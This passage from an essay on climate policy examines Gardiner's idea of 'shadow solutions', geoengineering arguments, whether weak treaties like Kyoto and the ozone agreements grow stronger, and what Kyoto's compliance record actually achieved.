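Interest in the subject revived in 2006, when the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen proposed research on spraying sulphate particles into the stratosphere to block some sunlight. Crutzen thought that cutting emissions was by far the better policy, but called the hope that the world would do so "a pious wish". Global emissions had risen by almost 30% between 1990 and 2005. Gardiner (2010), in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, reconstructs the reasoning:

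1. Cutting emissions is by far the best policy, but governments have made little progress and probably won't make much soon.
2. If this continues, people may face a choice, probably fifty years or more from now, between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering.
3. Both are bad, but geoengineering is less bad, so they should choose it.
4. They won't be able to choose it unless scientists start serious research soon.
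5. So scientists should start now.

Gardiner responds to this "Arm the Future" argument by pointing out that nobody is in the emergency yet. Someone who sees a child drowning in a pond should pull him out without stopping to ask how he got there, but someone who only expects that children might fall in can build a wall. Giving later people a tool they would otherwise lack looks generous, but present people have other ways to help. They could start a crash programme to produce cheap clean energy, stockpile solar panels for an emergency, or set up a scheme for climate refugees. Research on the tool might also bring the emergency closer by making governments feel less need to cut emissions.

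The argument is also unclear about who "we" are. If people alive now fail to act, the people forced to choose geoengineering will mostly belong to later generations. Someone who puts others in danger usually owes them more than a risky way out. Gardiner suggests that present people might owe their successors a very large compensation fund, or might even have to try risky geoengineering on themselves to spare others the need. A research programme is a very small sacrifice by comparison.

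He tests the reasoning on a family that fears social collapse. The family could argue that fighting to survive would be less bad than starving, and that they cannot fight well without practice, so they should take the children out of school now and train them in combat. Each step resembles one in the original argument. But if the family devoted itself to this training while it could still help prevent the collapse, it would be evading its responsibilities.

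Gardiner also finds a paradox in arguments of this kind. Their proponents assume that governments are too slow to cut emissions, yet imagine the same governments managing geoengineering responsibly. Responsible management would mean compensating countries whose rainfall was disrupted and planning how to stop, since temperatures would rise quickly if the spraying ended suddenly. Like cutting emissions, this would be expensive and politically difficult. A generation that wanted to leave the problem to its successors would have little reason to take these precautions. It could pay only for the spraying, leaving later generations dependent on it while carbon dioxide continued to acidify the oceans.

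This doesn't make all geoengineering research a shadow solution. Gardiner accepts that even deployment could be justified in some circumstances, and a government that cut emissions steeply while funding research would not meet the second condition of the definition. Refusing to consider the technology could also harm future generations. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wants European policy on reflecting sunlight to account for the harm that both action and inaction would do to them.

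Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) lists delayed emissions cuts among the dangers of relying on geoengineering, whereas some supporters of research expect no such delay because geoengineering is a poor substitute for cutting emissions. If they are right, Gardiner's worry about a self-fulfilling emergency is much weaker, but his objection about what present people owe would remain.

### Neighbouring ideas and hard cases

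Gardiner's 2026 paper uses a dictionary definition of greenwashing: spreading misleading information that hides harm to the environment in order to look good. An advertisement can do this without any policy behind it, whereas a shadow solution requires a policy, though every figure in that policy may be accurate. For example, an oil company might promise to eliminate emissions from its offices and refineries but not from the fuel it sells. If the company hides the exclusion, it is greenwashing. If it prints the exclusion on the first page and still presents the pledge as its answer to climate change, it is harder to accuse of greenwashing, but the pledge may still be a shadow solution.

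The political scientist Murray Edelman described something close to a shadow solution in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964). He argued that many laws reassure a large, unorganized public while small, organized groups get the material benefits. In his cases, the people being reassured are also the ones who lose out, and they could in principle organize. When a policy passes burdens to later generations, it reassures people living now, who may even gain from it. The forty-year sea walls don't fit Edelman's account well because they actually protect voters as well as reassure them. On Gardiner's definition, that protection is one of the narrower concerns the policy meets.

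Sociologists have found that ordinary organizations often separate what they say from what they do. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organizations adopt the structures society expects of them but keep those structures apart from their daily work, a practice now called decoupling. In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), Nils Brunsson added that an organization facing incompatible demands may satisfy some with talk and others with action, so bold talk can make it easier not to act. Robert Keohane and David Victor, whom Gardiner quotes, use "organized hypocrisy" to describe general promises about the climate from countries unwilling to pay much to keep them.

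Both ideas depend on a gap between words and deeds. But a shadow solution can exist without a broken promise, because governments could fully carry out the medium measure and still be wrong to say that it protected future generations.

A disputed case is a health ministry that opens a pandemic office because respectable ministries have one, and then never consults it. This is decoupling, but it is unclear whether wanting to look respectable is a narrow concern in Gardiner's sense. The office probably should count as a shadow solution if the ministry would have resisted one with real powers, since the powerless office then helps it avoid a stronger one. If officials copied other ministries without much thought, decoupling is the better description.

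The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov (2020) uses the term "empty institutions" for those that governments deliberately design not to deliver. Shadow solutions need not be deliberate, and they can be busy and well funded, as a large geoengineering programme would be. One of Dimitrov's examples of an empty institution is the United Nations Forum on Forests, which governments created in 2000 after failing to agree on a forest treaty. The forum was a disappointing fallback for governments that had wanted a treaty and a useful shield for those that had opposed one, which shows how hard it can be to assign one purpose to an institution with many founders.

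Honest failure is easier to recognize when a government responds to new information. It might take the best advice available, stockpile vaccine against the wrong virus, and buy a different one when it learns of the mistake. A government that never sought a second opinion on the first advice it got is harder to judge. It may have believed its stockpile would work. But if it didn't ask because it feared the answer would be expensive to act on, its own interests shaped the policy, and calling the failure honest is too generous.

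Shadow solutions are hardest to distinguish from fair compromises, because living people have serious claims too. Suppose the strong measure's cost of 20 would fall on families who can barely afford to heat their homes. Someone who cared equally about every generation might accept the medium measure until richer people could be made to pay. Gardiner worries about a similar-looking bargain, which he calls an unholy alliance, in which the rich buy the support of the poor with a larger share of the short-term gains and both leave the costs to future generations. The poor may well deserve the money. But if the rich could have paid them and also adopted the strong measure, the bargain is fair only among the living, and nobody represented the people who will bear the costs.

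## Weak first agreements: stepping stones or substitutes

Defenders of a weak agreement often admit that it is weak but say it is only a start. If they are right, what looks like a shadow solution may be a stepping stone that makes a stronger agreement more likely. In 2004, two scholars debated in *Ethics & International Affairs* whether this was true of the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that set emissions targets for rich countries.

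In 2001, 178 countries had reached a deal on the treaty. Margot Wallström, the European Union's environment commissioner, said that delegates could now "look our children in the eye". Belgium's energy minister, Olivier Deleuze, was more guarded, but still preferred "an imperfect agreement that is living" to a perfect one that did not exist. Gardiner (2004), in *The Global Warming Tragedy and the Dangerous Illusion of the Kyoto Protocol*, thought the euphoria misplaced. The argument runs roughly as follows:

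1. A climate treaty ought to protect future generations.
2. Kyoto does little for them. At best it is a prudent wait-and-see policy for people now alive.
3. The living have an incentive to prefer such a policy, because past emissions will cause most of the warming of the next few decades, and cuts made now mainly help later people.
4. Governments that saw Kyoto as a first step towards a full solution would be in more of a hurry to take the second.
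5. So Kyoto's weakness is no accident, and climate policy will stay ineffectual until people face the intergenerational problem.

The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre replied in the same issue, in *Global Warming* (2004):

1. Countries have managed to cooperate on other environmental problems with long time horizons, such as damage to the ozone layer.
2. The present generation is therefore less narrow in its concerns than game theorists suppose.
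3. Successful cooperation starts with measures so small that they seem inconsequential, but these set up institutions and scientific reviews that lead to much larger ones.
4. Kyoto, or something much like it, could be such a beginning.
5. So people who worry about its weakness should first persuade the United States to join.

Gardiner's fourth premise is open to doubt, because governments can be slow for reasons other than indifference. In *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”*, Magraw, a former American official, recalls that developing countries refused binding targets until rich countries had shown that they would cut their own emissions. If so, a modest first round was needed before there could be a second.

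DeSombre's third premise has a different weakness: it starts from the treaties that succeeded. Suppose nine out of ten strong environmental treaties began as weak ones. If another 81 weak treaties stayed weak for every nine that grew, a new weak treaty would still have only a one-in-ten chance of growing. Nobody has an exact count of the failures, but they are not rare. *Getting to Results* (Greenspan Bell, 2014) describes reviews of whether environmental treaties had protected species or reduced pollution, which raised fundamental doubts about how governments have made such treaties since 1972.

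### How the ozone treaties grew

The ozone layer shields life on Earth from ultraviolet light. In the 1970s the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners, could drift up and destroy the ozone layer. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) explains how governments went from a treaty with no cuts to a near-total ban.

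| Agreement | What rich countries had to do about the main CFCs | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna, 1985 | Take "appropriate" but unspecified measures | Joint research and exchange of information |
| Montreal, 1987 | Cut use to half of 1986 levels by 1999 | A freeze on halons, used in fire extinguishers; limits on trade with non-members |
| London, 1990 | Stop by 2000 | Controls on more CFCs and two solvents; a fund for developing countries |
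| Copenhagen, 1992 | Stop by 1996 | Controls on HCFCs and the pesticide methyl bromide; a permanent fund |

IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* reports that the Vienna Convention disappointed many people at the time. But DeSombre is surely right that governments would not have accepted in 1985 the terms they agreed to in 1992. They lacked the will, and they also lacked evidence, because no one had yet observed CFCs destroying ozone in the atmosphere. The discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica then gave the talks new urgency.

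The treaty also had an unusual procedure for tightening its terms. If two-thirds of the members voted to phase out a listed chemical faster, the new schedule became binding on all members, including those that had not voted for it, six months after formal notice and without ratification. Only adding a chemical to the list required an amendment, which a country could decline. Panels of scientists and engineers advised the members on what was necessary and feasible, and some of the engineers came from the industries concerned. Oil and gas representatives who had served on a halon panel changed how their companies fought fires.

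DeSombre disputes the claim that the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals was easy because substitutes were ready, though GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* lists accessible substitutes among the reasons for its success. DuPont had stopped looking for new substitutes at the start of the 1980s and resumed only in 1986, once governments had signed the Vienna Convention and begun to negotiate cuts. That year an industry alliance expected no fully satisfactory alternatives in the foreseeable future. In 1988 AT&T and DuPont announced competitively priced substitutes for electronics and food packaging.

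Many other substitutes cost five to ten times as much as the CFCs they replaced, so developing them made sense only if customers would have to buy them. The treaty guaranteed that, and taxes narrowed the price gap. The American tax on the most common CFCs rose from $1.37 a pound in 1990 to $5.35 in 1995.

*The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol* gives a less flattering account, in which the producers backed a phase-out only after they had found substitutes, and DuPont pushed for regulation because it was well placed to sell them. The dates mostly support DeSombre, since DuPont called for international rules during the Montreal negotiations, before the announcements of 1988. But it may already have known that its research was going well, and either way it stood to profit from the phase-out. American firms also expected strict rules at home and wanted their foreign competitors to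 face them too.

Members could trade the controlled chemicals only with one another, which gave importing countries a reason to join. China and India could make their own, so the trade restriction mattered less to them. They joined after the London meeting set up the fund, to which rich countries had contributed more than $847 million by early 1999.

The gradual approach gave some countries a reason to make the problem bigger first, because it promised to pay them for cuts later. Developing countries had a ten-year grace period in which they could increase their use of CFCs up to a limit. Those that did would later freeze at a higher level and could expect help with a larger conversion. In 1996 China applied for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others. The fund's managers eventually stopped paying for such projects.

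Ozone loss also threatened people already alive, and citizens in several countries who worried about their health pressed for regulation. Even a generation that cared only about itself might therefore have wanted a strong treaty, with only mistrust between countries standing in the way. So the ozone treaties are good evidence that weak agreements can grow stronger when countries don't trust one another, but much poorer evidence that they can do so when living people would prefer to leave the problem to later generations. DeSombre could answer that governments acted before anyone had measured any harm, but this shows only that they were cautious, not whether they meant to protect living people or future ones.

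The problem was also smaller in scope. A limited number of companies made CFCs, but Magraw points out that a much broader range of activities causes climate change, and that the number of measures needed may paralyse even a willing government.

### What high compliance can hide

Most rich countries stopped using ozone-depleting chemicals earlier than the ozone treaties required. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) explains why such a record can be less impressive than it sounds. Countries may comply because a treaty requires little of them. The paper illustrates this with a school board member who has cut the music budget. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds equally few in both, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility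 that her orchestras switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn.

Governments seldom sign treaties that they expect to break. Downs and colleagues therefore focus on an agreement's depth, meaning how far it changes behaviour from what the parties would have done without it. Suppose a country would have cut its pollution by 8% anyway. If it promises a 10% cut and delivers, it has complied fully, but the treaty has added only 2 percentage points. The treaty would add 17 points if the country promised 40% and managed 25%, even though it would have failed to comply.

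They also argue that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. In their model, two countries each tax the other's goods at 100% and consider a mutual reduction. The larger the reduction, the more either could gain by cheating. A threat to suspend the deal for two periods is enough to protect a 5% reduction, but even a threat to end it permanently can protect a reduction of only about 37%. Countries that won't punish cheats will therefore keep to shallow agreements, and we will learn little from their excellent compliance about whether they could manage more.

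Weak international rules on oil pollution from tankers eventually led to strong ones, but it took 24 years and a different method. From 1954, the rules limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but until 1978 tankers often discharged three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks and let ports detain ships without the right certificate. Detention could cost an operator $20,000 a day, and almost all owners complied.

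Downs and colleagues suspect that the Montreal Protocol itself was shallow, because most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before ratification. They quote a study by James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, which concluded that the treaty "codified" reductions polluters were already willing to make. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the 1987 terms as a triumph, and DeSombre can accept it, since she expects first steps to be shallow. But some of the early cuts may have resulted from the negotiations, because firms could see the rules coming. The complete phase-out is also harder to dismiss as something polluters were already willing to do.

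The Montreal Protocol also fits the claim about enforcement less well. Its trade limits gave it some force, but industry seems to have complied mainly because substitutes had become better value. Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than punishment has, but they doubt that governments know how to produce such changes deliberately. For CFCs, the prospect of a treaty, and then the taxes that accompanied it, produced such a change.

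### Do small measures crowd out larger ones?

Even an agreement that never grows may be better than nothing, unless it takes the place of a stronger one. Suppose a weak agreement is worth 5 and a later strong one would add 80. The weak one is worth having unless it lowers the chance of the strong one by more than 5/80, or about 6 percentage points. If it raises that chance by 10 points, its total value is 13. So a fairly small effect on later politics can matter more than the weak agreement's direct benefit.

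Researchers looked for such an effect in six experiments on attitudes to policy. In most of them, participants considered a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some also considered a green energy "nudge" that would give households renewable electricity unless they opted out. The nudge would cut emissions much less than the tax but would cost people almost nothing.

| Version | Support for the tax on its own, or considered first | Support for the tax alongside the nudge, or after it |
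|---|---:|---:|
| Mild description of the tax (201 people) | 70% | 55% |
| Mild description, repeated (401 people) | 72% | 63% |
| Description that stressed higher living costs (399 people) | 46% | 38% |
| Higher living costs, in a later experiment (about 400 people) | 45% | 26% |
| Higher living costs, but with a nudge about retirement savings (about 400 people) | 44% | 44% |
| Graduates of a public policy school (321 people) | 76% | 59% |

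The drops in the second and third rows could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is fairly clear. The retirement nudge made no difference, so people were not simply reluctant to support two policies at once. They apparently saw the green nudge as a painless way to deal with the same problem.

The last experiment suggests a remedy. Among people who considered the nudge first, 60% supported the tax, compared with 72% of those who were also told how little the nudge would achieve. Support for the nudge itself hardly changed. If this holds outside the laboratory, a small measure reduces support for a larger one mainly when people overestimate what the small one would achieve.

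These were hypothetical choices, made in a few minutes by people with no power to enact either policy. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) came closer to real politics by running experiments with activists and government officials as well as voters. It found that modest voluntary programmes by companies made all three groups less inclined to seek strict environmental laws, especially when a whole industry took part. A company that understood this could avoid some regulation at little expense.

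Whether displacement hurts the public depends on what the companies actually do. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) use a mathematical model to show that self-regulation can save administrative costs but also causes delays. Displacement could therefore be worthwhile, but *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* warns that this requires firms to make a genuine effort.

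The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a discouraging example. American manufacturers adopted it after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people and badly damaged the industry's reputation. Members promised to follow codes of safe and clean practice, but in its early years the programme had no explicit penalties for breaking them. In 2000 the management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other chemical firms and found that the members were improving their environmental performance more slowly. This doesn't show that Responsible Care prevented any law, but it suggests that membership would have been a poor substitute for one.

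Some evidence suggests that early measures can help bring about stronger ones. In 2021 Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber reported that reminding people of their own sustainable behaviour rarely reduced their support for climate policy and sometimes increased it. American rules on CFCs led American companies to campaign for international rules. Company pledges can also become drafts for legislation, as some AI safety pledges have.

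The experiments test how public demand changes when a small measure becomes available. They can't capture how industry changes over the following ten years, and much of the ozone treaties' effect came through such changes. A weak first step might therefore both reduce demand for the next one and make it cheaper, and no experiment has shown which effect is generally larger.

### Dangerous incrementalism

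In *Dangerous Incrementalism of the Paris Agreement*, Allan (2019) argues that the 2015 climate treaty is dangerous in two ways. It repackages rules that had already failed to do enough about emissions, and its supporters celebrated it so widely that many people thought a solution was at hand. This celebration is central to Allan's complaint. Only three of 50 press releases by non-governmental organizations were negative, although many people at the conference understood that the treaty would not solve the problem.

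They had reasons to applaud. After the failed Copenhagen talks of 2009, many feared that the United Nations process would not survive another collapse. Developing countries had also won a "ratchet", under which governments review their collective progress every five years and then submit pledges meant to be more ambitious. The ratchet is the gradualist's best argument for Paris, because it builds the expectation of a next step into the first. Allan agrees that it offers some hope, but points out that earlier climate agreements also had reviews, and their ambition stayed low.

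The comparison with the Montreal Protocol supports Allan here. A two-thirds vote could bind a reluctant member of the ozone treaty. Under Paris, each government writes its own pledge, so a review can embarrass a government but cannot change its pledge.

In 2004 DeSombre advised critics of Kyoto to put American membership first. In the Paris Agreement, the other countries more or less did this, accepting terms that the United States could adopt without new legal obligations. The United States then decided to withdraw under President Trump. It later rejoined, and a second withdrawal took effect in January 2026, as the Environmental Law Institute's *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* records. This is a reason not to weaken a treaty to please one country that can easily leave, though it doesn't rule out concessions that win lasting members.

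Allan's second danger also seems easier to avoid than the first. Governments and campaigners could have welcomed the treaty and said plainly how far it fell short. The experiment in which people learned how little the nudge would do gives some reason to think the treaty would have lost few supporters as a result.

### When a first step leads further

A weak agreement seems most likely to lead to a stronger one when it changes what powerful people stand to gain from the stronger one. The elite in the earlier table rejected the strong measure because it cost 20 and returned only 4 within ten years. If a treaty delivers the small measure and changes nothing else, the elite would still lose from the strong measure, and Gardiner's prediction should hold. But suppose the treaty led companies to find a cheaper technology, and the strong measure's cost fell from 20 to 2. The elite would then gain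 2 from the strong measure and only 1 from the small one, so they would choose the strong one. DeSombre's prediction about what governments do next would be correct, even if they were still acting for the reasons Gardiner gives.

A weak first agreement is also more likely to grow stronger if a majority can tighten the terms without asking every member again, if countries lose something by staying outside, and if new evidence is likely to reveal a harm to people now alive. It is less likely to grow stronger if it removes the part of the problem that voters notice, as may have happened when the 1963 test ban moved nuclear tests underground. It is also likely to stagnate if it gives an industry something to protect, such as a plant that the next step would close.

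How quickly an agreement deepens also matters. The rules on oil tankers eventually worked, and the sea could recover from much of the oil spilled in the meantime. If a treaty against a permanent harm took as long to become effective, it might come too late even if it deepened as DeSombre predicts.

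## The Kyoto Protocol and what it changed

Gardiner and DeSombre argued about the Kyoto Protocol in 2004, before it came into force, so neither could know what it would achieve. Complete figures for its target period appeared about ten years later. Several economists have also tried to estimate what emissions would have been without it.

### Allowances, trading and credits

Kyoto set limits on six greenhouse gases for 38 developed and formerly communist countries. Together, these countries were to emit about 5% less a year in 2008–2012 than they had in 1990. Developing countries had no limits. *The Kyoto Protocol* (Cooper, 2001) records that the European Union had to cut its emissions by 8%, while Australia could increase its own by 8% and Iceland by 10%. The EU then divided its target among its members, from a 28% cut for Luxembourg to a 27% increase for Portugal.

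Each country received one allowance for every tonne it was entitled to emit, and at the end it had to hand in one unit for every tonne it had actually emitted. Morel and Shishlov (2014), in *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol*, describe four ways to cover a shortfall:

- **Emissions trading:** a country could buy spare allowances from another country with a target.
- **Joint implementation:** it could pay for a project that cut emissions in another country with a target, and receive credits deducted from that country's allowances.
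- **Clean Development Mechanism:** it could pay for a project in a developing country and receive new credits.
- **Bubbling:** a group of countries could meet a joint target, as the EU did.

The Clean Development Mechanism was the riskiest of Kyoto's market mechanisms for the climate, because its credits added to the total that rich countries could emit. If a Chinese wind farm would have been built anyway, its credits allowed the buyer to emit more without a matching cut elsewhere. The rules therefore required projects to make cuts that would not otherwise have happened, which is hard to prove.

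A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period, and could not sell allowances in the meantime. These penalties were strict by the standards of environmental treaties, but they could deter only a country that meant to accept another target, and any country could withdraw.

### The price of saving the treaty

In 2001 President George W. Bush rejected Kyoto, saying it would cost the American economy and workers too much. To come into force, the treaty needed the support of developed countries responsible for 55% of developed countries' total carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Without the United States, it could not reach that threshold unless Russia joined. Japan was hesitating too, and Gardiner writes that Russia and Japan won significant concessions at the meetings in Bonn and Marrakesh later that year.

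At Bonn, governments agreed to unlimited emissions trading and generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests. Cooper points out that most EU members had refused these terms in The Hague eight months earlier, when the Clinton administration wanted them. The Europeans therefore conceded much of what the United States had asked for, but only after it had withdrawn.

At Marrakesh, small countries won an exemption for large industrial projects. Iceland used it to leave four plants, and 14% of its emissions, out of its total, and would otherwise have had to buy emission units. Forest and land-use rules helped more countries. Without them, Australia, Italy, New Zealand and Slovenia would all have exceeded their targets before trading. Australia had already secured the largest advantage in 1997, a rule that raised its baseline by 31.6% by letting it include land-use emissions from 1990.

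Russia ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2004, arguably in exchange for European support for its bid to join the World Trade Organization. The treaty came into force the following February.

### Full compliance and "hot air"

Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, found that all 36 countries that took part in the first period complied. Only nine emitted more than their targets allowed and had to use trading or credits. As a group, the 36 emitted an average of 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their commitment allowed.

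Most of that surplus existed before anyone signed the treaty. Industry in Russia, Ukraine and their neighbours collapsed after 1990 and emissions fell with it, but the treaty based these countries' allowances on what they had emitted before the collapse. Critics called the spare allowances "hot air". Suppose a country emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and 65 million in 1997, and its target is to stay at the 1990 level. If its emissions recover to 75 million, it can sell 25 million allowances to a country that has missed its own target. Both countries then comply with the treaty without having acted to reduce their emissions.

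By 1997, annual emissions in the formerly communist countries were 2.22 billion tonnes below the baseline. Morel and Shishlov calculate what the joint target would have been if negotiators had taken this into account:

| Measure for the 36 countries | Change from the baseline |
|---|---:|
| Actual target | −4% |
| Target without hot air | −22.5% |
| Emissions in 2008–2012, leaving out forests and land use | −21.4% |
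| Emissions in 2008–2012, under Kyoto's forest and land-use rules | −24.3% |

The group would have come close to the tougher target, and the forest rules would have let it meet the target. Hot air therefore does not explain the whole record, since the other developed countries would have complied as a group without it. Their economies grew while their emissions fell, but much of the fall had causes other than climate policy, such as a switch from oil to gas and the growth of services. The financial crisis also contributed, with developed countries' annual emissions dropping by 1.5 billion tonnes between 2007 and 2009.

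Kyoto also left out emissions from international shipping and aviation, which rose by 52% in the participating countries between 1990 and 2012. A country's total also excluded the emissions from making its imports. In the participating countries that were not formerly communist, the carbon dioxide emitted to make what people consumed, including imports, rose by 5.9% between 1990 and 2011.

The perfect record also depends on Canada's withdrawal from the treaty. Canada had ratified it, but its emissions were well above its target when it announced in December 2011 that it would leave. By leaving before the final accounting, it avoided having to buy units or face a penalty. *The Global Warming Tragedy and the Dangerous Illusion of the Kyoto Protocol* repeats a claim that Canada's prime minister had backed ratification mainly to leave a difficult problem for his successor, a political rival,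 which would be buck-passing on a timescale of a few years.

Japan bought enough emission units to meet its Kyoto target, then declined to take another target. Gardiner later unfairly grouped it with Canada as a country that missed its target and withdrew.

Full compliance is therefore weak evidence of effort, as Downs and colleagues would expect of a shallow agreement. With the United States and Canada included, the group already met its joint target on the day it adopted the treaty. Had both countries stayed in, the target would still have required the group to keep its emissions from rising again, but that is much less than a 5% cut suggests.

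Hot air also weakened the incentive to check credits. Ukraine had so many spare allowances that it could issue credits generously without endangering its own target. It used the least demanding baseline possible for projects that cut nitrous oxide emissions from nitric acid production. France, which had few allowances to spare, used a much stricter one.

### Compared with a world without Kyoto

A better measure of effort is the treaty's depth, meaning how much it changed emissions from what they would have been without it. But nobody can observe that baseline, and the main studies disagree about how to estimate it.

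| Study | Comparison | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Aichele and Felbermayr | 40 countries with and without targets, before and after ratification | Domestic emissions down about 7%, but no fall in emissions from consumption |
| Almer and Winkler | 15 Western countries, each against a weighted mix of places without targets | No lasting, statistically significant cut |
| Maamoun | Industrialized countries as a group against a "No-Kyoto" scenario | Emissions about 7% lower |

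*Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) compared average emissions in 1997–2000 with those in 2004–2007. Emissions per person grew by about 4% in countries with targets and 20% in the others. But countries that expected their emissions to fall may have been more willing to accept targets. To allow for this, the study used membership of the International Criminal Court to help predict which countries would commit to Kyoto. Governments that like international agreements tend to join both, and joining the court should not directly affect a country's emissions.

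This method produced the estimate of a 7% fall in domestic emissions. The study also measured each country's carbon footprint, which adds the emissions from making its imports and subtracts those from making its exports. Suppose a country emits 100 units at home and has a footprint of 110. If it cuts its domestic emissions to 93 by importing more steel, and its footprint stays at 110, global emissions have not fallen. On average, the footprints of committed countries did not fall, and their net carbon imports rose by about 14 percentage points as a share of their domestic emissions. The pair's *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2011) also found that committed countries' carbon imports from uncommitted ones rose by around 8%.

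Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, think the 7% is spurious. Emissions in countries without targets were already growing faster before Kyoto, so a simple comparison can make a difference that would have widened anyway look like an effect of the treaty. They also suspect that including formerly communist countries exaggerated the effect. The earlier study partly supports this, since the effect it found on domestic emissions disappeared when it left out all eight of those countries.

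Almer and Winkler built a "synthetic" version of each country, a weighted mix of places without targets whose emissions had followed a similar path before ratification. They made one set of mixes from countries and another from American states. Actual emissions afterwards were, if anything, higher than those of the synthetic countries. The only significant cut in their main results was in Belgium in 2005. The method can detect a large shock, as it did for Poland, where it showed a fall of about 40% in emissions by 2000 after communism collapsed.

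It is less convincing as a test for a small effect. Even before ratification, the mixes made from states typically missed actual emissions by 2% to 12%, depending on the country, and errors of that size could easily hide a real cut of 7%. Some of the mixes also look odd. Synthetic Portugal was Nevada alone, and synthetic France was 87% Delaware, though leaving out both states hardly changed the results.

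Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, used a related method and found emissions about 7% below the "No-Kyoto" scenario. In Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success*, Maamoun defends analyzing countries together because Kyoto was a collective agreement, and one country's cuts achieve little if the others do not act. Pooling countries should also make a small average effect easier to detect, but it does not show whether emissions moved abroad, and Maamoun accepts that some did.

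It seems plausible that the protocol cut emissions within the participating countries by a few per cent, though increases elsewhere may have offset much of that. The evidence on imports is weaker than it looks because the footprint data end in 2007, before the target period began. None of these estimates is close to the 24% in the official record.

### What Kyoto left behind

Some of Kyoto's defenders point more to the policies and institutions it encouraged than to the measured cuts. *Dōmo arigatō Kyoto* (Morel, Shishlov and Bellassen, 2014) calls the protocol's direct effect on domestic emissions unclear but credits it with international standards for measuring emissions and for judging projects that claim to reduce them. These standards were enforced to some extent. Ukraine, for example, lost the right to transfer credits abroad for several months after reviewers found that its accounts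 were incomplete.

Kyoto also supported the EU's emissions trading system, which makes companies hand in an allowance for each tonne they emit. When a company sold an EU allowance across a border, a Kyoto allowance moved with it, and companies could use credits from Kyoto projects to meet part of their obligations. Western European countries acquired more than a billion credits, so the treaty created a real market. But the price of credits from joint implementation eventually fell below 50 cents a tonne, far too low to give many firms a reason to change what they built.

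Grubb, a professor of climate change policy at University College London, makes a stronger claim for the treaty. Emissions in the EU and Japan in 2008–2012 were at least 20% below the central projections made after 1997, and compliance cost the EU less than 0.1% of its income, when many experts had expected four to ten times as much. The comparison with projections overstates Kyoto's effect, since forecasters in the late 1990s could not have foreseen the financial crisis. The low cost is encouraging for climate policy, but it also suggests that governments could have promised more.

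Having learned from hot air, governments limited each country's new allowances for the second period, 2013–2020, to its average emissions in 2008–2010. Ukraine had offered a target 24% below its 1990 emissions, which sounds demanding but would have let its emissions rise by 81%. The new rule limited its allowances to 58% below the 1990 level.

This is some evidence for DeSombre's view that weak agreements can improve. However, the stricter rules applied to a much smaller group. Russia, Japan and New Zealand took no targets for the second period, and the countries that did produced less than 15% of world emissions. The EU and the United Kingdom largely beat their targets (Air Pollution & Climate Secretariat, 2024), but the amendment that set them came into force only on the last day of 2020.

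### Was it a shadow solution?

Kyoto was supposed to serve a convention that promised to protect present and future generations, but it fell well short. Cooper cites an estimate that it would prevent 0.05°C of warming by 2050, even if the United States took part and every country kept to its limit after 2012.

The narrow interests of governments explain some of Kyoto's terms, but it is less clear that they explain this weakness. Negotiators knew about the hot air in 1997 and expected the United States to buy much of it, so they accepted a target that rich countries could meet partly by paying for cuts that had already happened. Iceland's exemption and Australia's baseline also suited the countries that asked for them. These terms best fit the idea of a shadow solution.

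Europe's conduct fits the idea of a shadow solution less well. In 2001 its governments rescued the treaty when they could have let it die and blamed Washington, and they built a trading system that imposed costs on their own companies. A government that cared about later generations might also have given Russia spare allowances if the alternative was no treaty. And 0.05°C is so little that Kyoto hardly protected living people either, unlike a sea wall that lasts forty years. If the treaty served the narrower concerns of the people who made it, it did so mostly by giving them political credit for acting at little expense. The reporting rules are hard to see as a shadow solution, because they made weak performance easier to expose.

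The makers' own praise for the treaty is the best evidence that they oversold it. Besides Wallström's remark about looking children in the eye, Gardiner quotes New Zealand's energy minister, Pete Hodgson, who called the Bonn deal "probably the most comprehensive and difficult agreement in human history". The deal left out the largest emitter and every developing country, so it was not comprehensive, though it may have been difficult.

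Other supporters acknowledged Kyoto's weaknesses. Olivier Deleuze, the Belgian minister who preferred an imperfect living agreement, said he could name at least ten of its shortcomings. Supporters often described it as only a first step, and the German climate scientist John Schellnhuber wrote in 2007 that it was "never expected to be more" than a "miserable precursor" of a proper climate regime. A government that openly called Kyoto only a first step in 2001 was not offering a shadow solution, even if it signed the same text as a government that claimed to have protected its grandchildren.

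## The Paris Agreement: progress or the appearance of progress

Kyoto set binding targets for rich countries, whereas under the Paris Agreement, adopted in December 2015, nearly every country is expected to write its own pledge. Ban Ki-moon, then the UN Secretary-General, said that people could now "look into the eyes of our children and grandchildren", much as Wallström had after the Kyoto talks of 2001. Gardiner thinks Ban's claim was no better founded than hers.

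### How the agreement works

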